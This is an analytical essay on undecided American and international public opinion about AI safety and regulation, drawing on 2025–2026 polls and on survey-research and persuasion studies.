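# Undecided publics and the politics of AI safety

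## What people have and have not decided about AI safety

AI safety means preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People could misuse the technology, for instance to develop a biological weapon or to attack hospitals and power grids, or the systems themselves could cause harm if humans lost the ability to control them or shut them down. Experts disagree about how likely either danger is and about what governments should do. Pollsters now ask the public versions of the same questions several times a year, mostly in the United States. Americans largely agree on some of these questions, but on others a third or more say they are not sure.

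Two groups are trying to persuade that public. One is safety advocates, who campaign for stronger limits on advanced AI. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, quote two of their best-known appeals, both from 2023. The first is a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The second is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. Advocates also run polls. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports that likely American voters prefer mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, a figure that also serves as an argument to legislators.

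The other persuaders are the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They also propose regulations, so the dispute is often over which rules to adopt and who should write them.

Undecided people are easy to miscount. Someone is undecided if they take no position, answering "not sure", "don't know" or "not enough information". Someone who answers "equal harm and good" or "neither" has taken a middle position. For *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 how AI would affect society over the next 20 years. Forty per cent expected a negative impact, 16% a positive one and 31% equal parts of both, while 13% were not sure. Adding the last two figures would wrongly put the undecided share at 44% instead of 13%. Older data can make this mistake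 hard to avoid. Rice and Wu used a survey of 20 economies from 2019 and 2020 in which 14.2% of people had volunteered "both", "neither" or "don't know", or had refused to answer, and excluded them all from their analysis as one group.

### Where most Americans have an answer

Few Americans are undecided about the direction AI policy should take. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace, which leaves only a few per cent without an answer. In February, Gottfried and colleagues found almost the same majority, 63%, even though they offered a "not sure" option and 16% chose it.

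Opinion on regulation is just as lopsided. In the second of two survey waves reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in June and July, 68% of 1,320 American adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said it had done about the right amount, 8% said it had done too much and 1% were not sure.

Mentioning that regulation could slow AI development does not change these results much. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), 86% of American adults supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. When a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy group, asked American adults to choose between safety rules and speed, 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure.

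Americans also have settled feelings about the danger. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 25% were not. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

The public's distrust is also settled. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. In the February Pew survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and only 7% were not sure. Labow reports that 39% trust neither major party to handle AI well, which is a negative judgment of both parties and shouldn't be mistaken for indecision.

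### Where many do not

Many people are undecided when pollsters ask who should be in charge of AI. In the spring wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, which covered 1,330 adults, 33% were not sure whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), an online poll of 1,690 American adults by a private polling firm, 35% were not sure whether the government or the AI companies should generally have the final say when they disagree about safety. In the same survey, 33% were not sure, or lacked the information to say, whether the regulations that AI companies propose mainly protect the public or mainly benefit the companies. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether one particular Anthropic model was safe. Although the question began "If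 you had to pick", 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

| Question put to American adults | Source and date (2026) | Most common answer | Middle answer | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too quickly? | Labow, September | Too quickly, 64% | About the right pace, 25% | A few per cent |
| Has government done enough to regulate AI? | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Too little, 68% | About the right amount, 22% | 1% |
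| What will AI do to the US over ten years? | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Negative impact, 39% | Equal, 35% | 8% |
| What will AI do to US competition with China? | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Negative impact, 43% | Equal, 22% | 30% |
| Who should lead on regulation? | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Federal government, 52% | None offered | 33% |
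| Who should have the final say on safety? | Verasight, June | Government, 49% | None offered | 35% |
| Whose interests do industry proposals serve? | Verasight, June | The companies', 43% | Both equally, 15% | 33% |
| Whom do you trust on one Anthropic model? | Verasight, June | US government, 30% | None offered | 56% |

Some of the contrast in the last column probably comes from the format of the questions, since people choose "not sure" more readily when a pollster offers it. But format cannot explain all of it, because the undecided share also varies by subject when the format stays the same. In the spring, the Annenberg researchers asked about AI's likely effect on seven areas of life, using the same wording and answer options each time. Ten per cent of people were not sure about medical research, 17% about the economy, 26% about household utility costs and 30% about competition with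 China.

Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports on a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, taken in December 2025, in which 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to AI. Voters were divided over who should oversee it: 28% said the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. Nearly everyone gave an answer, and no answer drew as many as a third of voters. Some of those voters surely had firm views, but a public in which a third of people have no preference might well produce a similar spread when it has to choose from a list.

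The undecided group is large enough to change some of these results. Among Americans who picked a side in the Verasight survey, the government beat the companies as final judge of safety by about three to one. If every undecided person chose the companies, they would be nearly tied with the government, 50% to 49%. If every undecided person chose the states over the federal government, the federal lead would shrink from 52–15 to 52–48. The 68% who say the government has done too little could not lose their lead this way, because almost everyone else already disagrees with them. The undecided are unlikely to all choose the same side, but a politician who cites the government's 49% as a mandate is relying on a figure that could change a lot.

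### Who the undecided are

Annenberg's tables split the answers by age, party and use of AI in the past month. The answers differ most clearly by AI use on whether Washington or the states should lead. Forty-two per cent of non-users were not sure, compared with 34% of light users and 28% of heavy users. The sample included only 195 non-users, so their figure could be off by around nine points either way. Fifty-three per cent of non-users had heard little or nothing about AI, compared with 5% of heavy users.

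Roughly four in five of the undecided, however, had used AI within the month. Non-users made up 16% of American adults in that wave and account for about 7 of the 33 percentage points of undecided adults. Non-users do have opinions on other questions about AI. In the same spring wave, 67% of them said the government had done too little to regulate it, and 1% were not sure. Many people who want more regulation, then, cannot say who should be responsible for it.

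Thirty-seven per cent of Republicans and 28% of Democrats were not sure who should lead, a real but modest gap. The figure for independents was 38%, though this group has only 162 people and includes some who gave no party.

The evidence on age is mixed. Annenberg found no age pattern in uncertainty about federal or state leadership, with 36% unsure among adults under 30, 30% among those aged 30 to 49, 36% among those aged 50 to 64 and 31% among those 65 and over. Verasight found that 22% of adults under 30 were unsure who has the final say, compared with 42% of those aged 50 to 64. Older Americans are also less sure about some of AI's consequences. In the summer wave, 23% of people 65 and over could not say how AI would affect the environment, compared with 5% of those under 30. Age made little difference on the Anthropic model, with more than half of every age group saying they did not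 know enough.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The longest-running American series comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Between June 2025 and June 2026, the share who were more concerned went from 50% to 52%, the share who were equally concerned and excited from 38% to 37%, and the share who were more excited from 10% to 9%, all within the margin of error. Opinion changed more between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the "more concerned" share rose from 38% to 52% and the "equally concerned and excited" share fell from 46% to 36%.

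Opinion moved more in Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) puts the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good at 39%, up from 31% a year before. The share who see equal harm and good fell to 52%, from 57% in Gallup (2025), and 9% said AI does more good. These three answers add up to 100%, so there was no undecided group for the pessimists to draw on. Their gain came mostly from the middle group and partly from people who had been positive. It was also partly a recovery, since the share who saw more harm had been 40% in 2023.

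Gallup and Pew Research Center both found that young Americans have become more wary of AI. Among those under 30, the share answering "more harm" in Gallup's polling rose from 36% to 47% in a year. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share of the same age group who are more concerned than excited rose from 47% to 55%.

The share of undecided people has fallen slowly on questions that a pollster has asked twice with a "not sure" option. When Pew asked whether AI will mean more or fewer American jobs, the "not sure" share fell from 16% in August 2024 to 14% in June 2026, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%. On confidence in the government to regulate AI, "not sure" fell from 9% in 2024 to 7% in February 2026. There is no comparable trend data for the questions with the most undecided people. Annenberg asked about federal and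 state leadership in the spring but not in the summer, so the 33% is a single reading taken before much of what happened in 2026.

### The undecided in other countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries conducted in the first half of 2025. It gives the "don't know" shares for each country, which can help show whether Americans are unusually undecided about AI. One question asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and included "not sure" as an option. Another was Pew's standard question on concern and excitement about AI.

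| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI | Do not trust it | Not sure | No answer on concern or excitement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% | 47% | 9% | 1% |
| Germany | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 30% | 13% | 2% |
| Japan | 41% | 39% | 21% | 1% |
| Argentina | 33% | 43% | 23% | 6% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 37% | 15% | 20% |
| India | 89% | 4% | 3% | 26% |

Americans were more decided than people in most countries about whether to trust their own regulators. In the typical country 12% were unsure, compared with 21% in Japan and 23% in Argentina. Lack of exposure cannot explain the Japanese figure, because 53% of Japanese adults had heard a lot about AI, the highest share in the survey, and all but 1% could say how it made them feel, though most gave the middle answer. Many Japanese people had no view on whether their government could regulate AI well.

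India is close to the reverse. Twenty-six per cent of adults there gave no answer when asked about their concern or excitement over AI, and only 14% had heard a lot about it, yet 89% trusted their country to regulate it. So many people are unlikely to have formed a view of AI regulation in particular, and were more likely expressing confidence in the Indian government. Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country on AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats.

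These comparisons are rough because interviewers visited people at home in India, Nigeria and Argentina and telephoned them in Japan, Germany and Britain, while most Americans answered online. The fieldwork also predates the American shifts of 2026, although opinion may have changed less elsewhere. Ipsos (2026), which surveyed 32 countries, reports that attitudes have barely moved since the arrival of ChatGPT changed them sharply between the 2022 and 2023 editions of its annual survey.

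If people can judge AI regulation by their general feelings about the government, an undecided person can form an opinion on it without learning much about AI. That opinion could come from a party leader, an accident, or whichever advocate or company reaches the person first. What leads undecided people to form an opinion, and does that opinion last?

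## What a "not sure" answer measures

A poll records what a person said on one day. Someone who answered "not sure" may have no view, may have conflicting views, or may not have understood the question. Someone who gave a definite answer may have made it up on the spot. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how to tell these cases apart. The distinction matters for AI because people with no view will respond differently to a campaign than people whose views were poorly measured.

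### Converse, Achen and the unstable answer

Philip Converse, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, started the argument with *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used interviews in which Michigan researchers asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. The interviewers told people that nobody expected them to have an opinion on everything. Even so, on a typical issue only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected from coin tosses.

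People do change their minds, so instability alone proved little. Converse's stronger evidence was how the test-retest correlation changed as the gap between interviews grew. This correlation measures how closely people's answers match when they are asked the same question again, with 1 a perfect match. If it were 0.4 over two years because people were steadily changing their minds, it should fall to about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 over four. On the power and housing question it hardly fell at all. Converse concluded that a small group had firm views and gave the same answer every time, while everyone else answered more or less at random. He called the random answers non-attitudes. If he was right, the correlation roughly equals the share of people with firm views, however long the gap between interviews. If thirteen in twenty people took the same side both times, about 30% would have firm views,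 since 30% plus half of the other 70% makes 65%.

Christopher Achen went back to the same interviews in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He treated each answer as a person's real attitude plus some error, which might come from a vague question or from answer options that fit nobody well. The observed correlation is then the product of two numbers. One is the reliability of the question, meaning how well the answers would match if no attitude had changed. The other is the stability of the attitude itself. Two interviews cannot separate them, but three can, as long as the question is equally reliable each time:

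- 1956 to 1958: observed correlation = reliability × stability over the first two years
- 1958 to 1960: observed correlation = reliability × stability over the next two years
- 1956 to 1960: observed correlation = reliability × both stabilities

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability. If all three observed correlations are 0.4, the reliability is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.4, and the attitudes must have been perfectly stable. So unchanging attitudes measured with bad questions would also produce the flat pattern that Converse read as random answering. Many of Achen's corrected correlations were close to 1.

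Both readings fit the same numbers, but if non-attitudes were the cause, answers should change most among people who know and care little about politics. Achen found that education and political interest explained little of the instability, and he blamed the questions. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder added support in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). When they averaged each person's answers to many questions on one subject, so that the errors partly cancelled, opinions became about as stable as party loyalty. But a stable average shows only that people have a general leaning, not that they hold a view on any particular policy.

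American opinion on AI seems to show much the same gap between a leaning and a view on a policy. Most people want more regulation, but a third cannot say who should do it. Some of that third may be reacting to the question, as Achen suggested. A careful person might not want to choose whether the government or a company should have the final say on safety without knowing what the two disagreed about.

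### Zaller's model of how people answer

John Zaller argues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people hold many considerations, meaning reasons or impressions that tilt an answer one way, rather than one attitude for a pollster to uncover. In his account, they receive messages from the news, politicians and friends, and accept some and reject others. When a pollster calls, they answer from whatever comes to mind without reviewing everything they have accepted, and the things they heard or thought about recently come to mind most easily.

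John Zaller and Stanley Feldman had interviewers ask people what they were thinking about as they answered survey questions. Many people raised points on both sides, and their answers were less stable from one interview to the next. Someone who has read that AI speeds up drug discovery, and also that criminals use it to attack hospitals, might therefore give one answer in March and another in July without having changed their mind. Zaller used "no opinion" only for people to whom nothing came to mind. People who saw points on both sides usually gave an answer, but not a stable one, so they are part of the undecided public even though pollsters don't count them there.

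Zaller also had a formula for who changes their mind:

chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it

Attention to politics has opposite effects on the two terms. Attentive people are more likely to come across a message and understand it. They are also more likely to reject it, because they already hold more considerations and can tell when a message comes from the other side. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

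| Attention to politics | Ordinary message | Very loud message | Message with no party label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Middle | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| High | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

An ordinary message shifts the opinions of people who pay moderate attention more than three times as often as those of the least or most attentive. The least attentive would accept nearly any message but rarely hear one, while the most attentive hear nearly all of them and reject them. If a message is prominent enough to reach people who normally ignore politics, as news of a disaster or a war would be, the least attentive shift most.

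The last column probably describes AI better. Highly attentive people resist persuasion partly by recognising which side a message comes from, and that has been hard to do on AI. In September 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild 2026) described President Trump as committed to rapid development, other Republicans as more nuanced and Democrats as having no common position. Without clear party cues, attentive people lose some of their resistance and become the easiest group to persuade. If the parties later take clear sides, the pattern should shift back towards the first column.

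One part of the model is easy to check roughly against AI polling. Using AI is a fair sign that someone has received information about it, though it is not the same as paying attention to politics. In the spring wave of its survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked American adults what AI would do to the country over ten years. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 23% were not sure, compared with 8% of light users and 5% of heavy users.

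### Opinions about a law that did not exist

The clearest evidence for non-attitudes comes from asking people about things that don't exist. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which was fictitious, should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion anyway. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, a tenth or less gave one.

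Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran similar experiments on real issues and collected many of them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They gave randomly chosen halves of a sample two versions of a question, one of which explicitly offered "don't know" or "no opinion". Offering that option typically raised the share choosing it by around 20 percentage points. Schuman and Presser used the term "floaters" for people who choose the option when it is offered but otherwise pick a side. Among the people who still picked a side, the balance of opinion usually stayed about the same.

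They also asked about real but obscure bills, such as the Monetary Control Bill of 1979. Few people could have known what was in it, and many seem to have guessed from the name that it would hold down prices. People make up such answers on the spot, but they base them on their general feelings about inflation or the government.

Something similar may be happening on AI regulation. People who did not use AI were often unsure how it would affect the country, but nearly all of them gave an answer on whether the government had regulated it enough, usually that it had not. Some of them presumably have a firm view that new technology needs rules. Others were probably answering from their feelings about technology companies or the government, and a campaign that changed those feelings could also change their answers.

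The experiments also suggest that a low "not sure" figure may only mean that the pollster didn't offer the option. Annenberg recorded nobody as unsure about building new data centres in their area, but 30% in the spring chose "neither" supporting nor opposing them. Some of the people who gave that middle answer would surely have chosen "not sure" if it had been offered.

Two polls from June 2026 allow a rough test of Schuman and Presser's finding about balance. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters whether companies or the federal government should lead on safety standards, and described each approach in a sentence (*AI Toplines*, 2026). The government was chosen by 62% and companies by 24%, while 14% were not sure. Verasight asked American adults a shorter question about who should have the final say, and 35% were not sure. Among people who took a side, the government's share was almost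 the same, at 72% in the institute's poll and about three-quarters in Verasight's. The two polls sampled different publics and asked different questions, so the match could be luck. If it isn't, the third who were unsure in Verasight's poll lean much the same way as everyone else when the options are briefly explained.

### How stable opinions on AI were over four months

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 adults in both waves of its survey, in February–March and June–July 2026, so Converse's test can be applied to AI. Annenberg calculated a test-retest correlation of 0.64 for answers about AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for answers about data centres in the person's area. For two questions about people's own experience, the correlation was 0.66 for how often they had used AI in the past month and 0.56 for how much they had heard about it.

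How often somebody used AI last month is a matter of fact, yet people's answers to that question four months apart matched no better than their opinions about AI's effect on the country. The difference between 0.64 and 0.66 is well within sampling error. Both use and opinions can really change in four months, but if most opinions about AI's impact were non-attitudes, they should have been much less stable than reports of behaviour.

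However, Annenberg calculated the 0.64 from only 1,089 people, about 150 fewer than for data centres, which implies that it left out anyone who was not sure in either wave. If the missing people had answered at random, the correlation for the whole panel would have been about 0.64 × 1,089 / 1,241 = 0.56. The true figure is probably between 0.56 and 0.64.

Converse would have taken the correlation of 0.64 to mean that roughly two-thirds of those who answered twice had firm views and one-third were guessing. Achen would first have asked how reliable the question was. Annenberg has only two waves, too few to calculate the reliability, so it has to be assumed. If it is 0.8, the correlation between people's real attitudes is 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8. The table repeats this calculation for other reliabilities.

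| Annenberg question | Observed correlation | If reliability is 0.7 | If reliability is 0.8 | If reliability is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| New data centres in the area | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Own use of AI | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| How much heard about AI | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Single survey questions about attitudes often have a reliability below 0.8, which would raise the corrected figures. A correlation of 0.8 is strong but leaves room for real movement. If attitudes to AI followed a bell curve, about one person in five would be on the other side of the midpoint after four months.

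The correlation for data centres is harder to interpret. Opposition to them rose from 49% to 61% between the two waves, so the correlation is lower partly because people changed their minds by different amounts. A few may have learned since the first wave that a company planned to build one nearby. Non-attitudes would also lower the correlation, but they would not explain why so many people moved in the same direction.

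None of these four questions leaves a third of people undecided. Annenberg asked about federal or state leadership in only one wave, so that question has no test-retest figure. If Converse's argument applies anywhere in AI polling, it most likely applies to people who picked a level of government because the question listed two.

### The same ban at 57% and 38%

A person's answer can also change when their view has not, because the pollster has changed the alternative. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, reports likely voters' choices between a local ban on new data centres and two different alternatives, with the ban worded identically each time. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, the ban won by 57% to 21%. When it was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency standards, along with job protections, the ban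 lost by 38% to 47%.

The 19-point drop does not prove that people were making up their answers, because a voter who likes regulated data centres best, a ban second and unregulated data centres least would consistently choose the ban in the first pairing and reject it in the second. The third pairing supports this reading, since regulated data centres beat unregulated ones by 73% to 6%. Quoting either figure for the ban as "support for a ban" would be misleading, because someone who hears a plain question about banning data centres has to imagine what will happen otherwise. A ban was chosen by 57% when the alternative was unregulated data centres and by 38% when it was regulated ones.

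The swing was even larger for AI itself. The institute asked about a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research shows they would be safe. The ban won by 63% to 17% against no regulation, but lost by 66% to 21% against mandatory safety standards. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 42% of them chose the ban in the first and not in the second. An advocate for a ban could accurately cite 63% support, and an opponent 21%, from the same two-day survey.

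Another pattern in the institute's questions fits Zaller's account better than it fits a stable ranking of policies. Three items asked people to agree or disagree with a bare statement, for example that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, and 9% to 10% were not sure. Seven items on specific proposals, such as government safety testing or export controls, came with an argument for and an argument against, and 15% to 19% were not sure. Hearing both sides seems to have made people less certain, as we would expect if arguments bring competing considerations to mind. This is only suggestive, because the items also differed in what they proposed and the institute did not randomly assign people to hear arguments or not. Still, the large majorities for bare statements, such as 86% for the off switch, come from questions that gave no argument against them.

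The institute has a stake in the issue, and it drew its sample from people who had signed up for online panels. Both are reasons for caution about the levels, but they matter less for the differences between pairings, because the same pollster and sample produced all of them.

### Which party Americans trust on AI

Answer options matter just as much when polls ask which party people trust on AI, the question politicians care about most. In September 2026, as Rothschild reported, a New York Times/Siena poll found that voters trusted Republicans over Democrats to handle AI by 42% to 40%, so 82% named a party. Less than two weeks later, the AP-NORC poll that Labow described found 23% of adults trusting the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans, a total of 44%. The totals differ because AP-NORC offered a third answer, that neither party can be trusted to do a good job, which 39% chose. AP-NORC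 also surveyed all adults, and those who don't vote are less likely to side with a party.

Other 2026 polls fall on either side of these two. Fox News (2026) reported an April poll of registered voters in which 97% chose a party. In Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% chose one and another 13% volunteered that there was no difference.

| Poll (2026) | Public | Democrats | Republicans | Neither or no difference | Everyone else |
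|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | Registered voters | 51% | 46% | Not reported | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | Voters | 40% | 42% | Not reported | 18% |
| AP-NORC, September | Adults | 23% | 21% | 39% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Registered voters | 42% | 29% | 13%, volunteered | 16% |

In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked a slightly different question and found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. So in three of these polls most Americans trust one party more on AI, and in the other two most don't.

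Some of the 39% who answered "neither" in AP-NORC's poll probably had no opinion. The centre's polls record very few people as giving no answer. In the same September survey, fewer than one adult in 200 answered "don't know" when asked whether the country was heading in the right direction (AP-NORC, 2026). When people give no answer on the president's performance, the interviewers ask which way they lean. A person who has never thought about the parties and AI may therefore find "neither" the closest answer to "I don't know". But the answer is worded as a criticism, and most people who gave it probably meant it as one.

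Schuman and Presser's rule about balance holds only partly here. Among people who named a party, 53% chose the Democrats in the Fox News poll, 52% in AP-NORC's and 49% in the New York Times/Siena poll, but 59% did in the Quinnipiac poll. The polls differed in dates, samples and wording, and the published figures don't show which of these produced the gap. But a 13-point Democratic lead in one poll and a 2-point Republican lead in another in the same month suggest that many voters had no fixed answer.

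A Quinnipiac University poll provides the best evidence that this uncertainty is about AI and not just about how pollsters ask. Quinnipiac asked the same voters the same question about seven issues. Between 4% and 6% had no opinion about which party would do better on health care, the cost of living, international conflicts, the economy, immigration and corruption, compared with 16% on AI. Party loyalty gives most voters a ready answer on the other six issues, whether or not they have studied them, but in late September 2026 it had not yet done so on AI for about one voter in six.

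## Whether the first message lasts

Campaigners often assume that the side that defines an issue early will keep its advantage, so voters with no party position on AI to follow look like an opportunity for whoever reaches them first. In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Lund gave students arguments on both sides of several questions and found that the side they read first had more influence, which he called the law of primacy in persuasion. Carl Hovland and Wallace Mandell repeated the experiment in the 1950s and found no consistent advantage for the first side.

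The order of the messages mattered less than the gaps between them. Norman Miller and Donald Campbell showed this in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion* (1959), using a damages trial transcript they had rearranged so that each side's case came in one block. Participants heard the second case either straight after the first or a week later, and gave their opinion either at once or after another week. The first side did better when people heard the two cases back to back and gave their opinion a week later. The second side did better when a week separated the cases and people answered immediately. Public debates look more like the second situation, because messages arrive weeks or months apart and a poll or vote may come soon after the latest one.

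### Running verdicts and scattered considerations

Psychologists explain these results by how people store what they hear. Some people update an overall judgment with each new message, then keep the judgment and forget the details. Milton Lodge, Marco Steenbergen and Shawn Brau found signs of this in *The Responsive Voter* (1995). They gave American adults campaign material about two fictional candidates and contacted them again up to a month later. Most had forgotten nearly all of the material, but their ratings of the candidates still reflected what they had liked and disliked in it.

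Other people reach no verdict at the time and, as in Zaller's model, answer from scattered considerations, so the latest message counts most.

The difference matters a lot when two sides compete. As a made-up example, suppose a message for a policy raises support by 10 points when people hear it alone, and an equally strong message against it lowers support by 10. Suppose also that scattered considerations lose 80% of their effect in three weeks, while people with a running verdict keep all of the first message's effect and give the second message half its normal weight. The same two messages then produce very different results.

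| How people hear and store the two messages | Support just after the second message | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once, equal weight | 0 | 0 |
| Three weeks apart, scattered considerations | +2 − 10 = −8 | About −2 |
| Three weeks apart, running verdict | +10 − 5 = +5 | +5 |

The first message has more influence only in the bottom row. In the middle row the second message has more influence, but most of its advantage is gone three weeks later, so speaking last helps only if the decision comes soon afterwards.

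### Competing frames

A frame presents an issue in a way that makes one consideration matter more than others. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, reports experiments on what happens when frames compete. In one experiment, participants read about a proposal to limit a city's growth. Other people had already rated the arguments for and against it. The strong arguments were that limits would preserve open space and that they would raise the cost of housing. The weak ones were that limits would build a sense of community and that the question was too complicated for voters.

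When participants heard a strong argument from each side, the two roughly cancelled out. A strong argument beat a weak one, even if participants heard the weak one more often. Weak arguments sometimes pushed knowledgeable participants toward the opposing side, apparently because the comparison made the weakness obvious. Getting in first with an unconvincing argument therefore achieves little once people hear a more convincing one. "Strong" here means only that people found the argument persuasive, whether or not it was true.

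All of these participants heard the competing arguments in one sitting. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman spread the messages over time. One experiment presented arguments about terrorism and civil liberties for and against the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law of 2001. To try to control how people stored what they read, the researchers asked some participants to rate how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law, which encourages people to update their overall opinion as they read. They asked others to rate how dynamic the wording was, which keeps attention away from the issue.

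Messages received together again cancelled out. When days or weeks separated them, most participants gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the first had faded. Participants who had judged each statement as they read it gave more weight to the first, and their opinions changed less over time. So the same campaign could end with a majority for or against the law, depending on the gap between messages and how carefully people had read them. But the researchers had to prompt the careful reading, and few people who see a political advertisement will rate how it has changed their mind.

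### Nanotechnology and other unfamiliar subjects

These experiments used issues on which participants could have had some earlier opinion. People are less likely to have one about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a survey of about 1,800 Americans in which 81% had heard little or nothing about it. Even so, 89% gave an opinion on whether its benefits outweighed its risks. The best predictor of their opinion was whether nanotechnology made them feel good or bad, which mattered about twice as much as how much they knew. This comparison somewhat overstates the influence of feelings, since saying that a technology makes you feel bad partly answers the question about its risks.

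The researchers gave 350 of the participants two paragraphs, one on possible benefits such as better treatments for disease and one on possible harms such as breathing in tiny particles. The information hardly changed the overall balance. Among people who read nothing, 53% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 57% of those who read the paragraphs. But some people's views became more favourable and others' less. The table gives average scores on a four-point scale, where a higher score means a more favourable view of benefits relative to risks.

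| Group | Read nothing | Read balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists, who want government to leave markets alone | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians, who put collective interests first | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Conservatives | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Liberals | 2.78 | 2.62 |

Individualists began slightly less favourable than communitarians and ended more favourable, a swing of 0.27 points. Conservatives and liberals also traded places. But the shifts are small, and the researchers used a lenient statistical test on a small group of readers, so the direction is more believable than the exact size. *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (Kahan, Braman, Slovic and colleagues, 2009), a journal article based on 1,862 adults, reached the same conclusion. Those adults divided according to their existing attitudes to technological risk.

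Familiarity may not win people over to a new technology, though its supporters often hope it will. In the survey, about 80% of people who had heard something about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. But information did not make the uninformed more favourable. The Cultural Cognition Project, the Yale research group behind the study, concluded that people who already liked technology had chosen to read about nanotechnology. AI companies that expect familiarity to win over the public could also be mistaken. Young Americans became more wary of AI between 2025 and 2026, though they are very unlikely to have become less familiar with it.

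James Druckman and Toby Bolsen got a similar result in *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), but with messages spread over time. They studied genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that might make solar cells more efficient but might also harm people's lungs. Adding a scientific finding to an argument made it little more persuasive. When the researchers contacted participants again, people tended to read new facts as supporting their first opinion, whether it was favourable or unfavourable, so the first message lasted here as the standard by which they judged the second.

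The first thing people associate with a technology can have a similar effect. In a later experiment that Kahan and Rejeski report, individualists saw more benefit in nanotechnology when the researchers emphasised consumer goods, while communitarians and egalitarians saw more risk. When the researchers emphasised monitoring pollution, the pattern reversed. Telling people that nanotechnology could remove arsenic from water or help defend against biological weapons made it seem more dangerous overall, apparently because people transferred their fear of these threats to the technology. Introducing AI to the public as a defence against catastrophe might also make it seem more dangerous.

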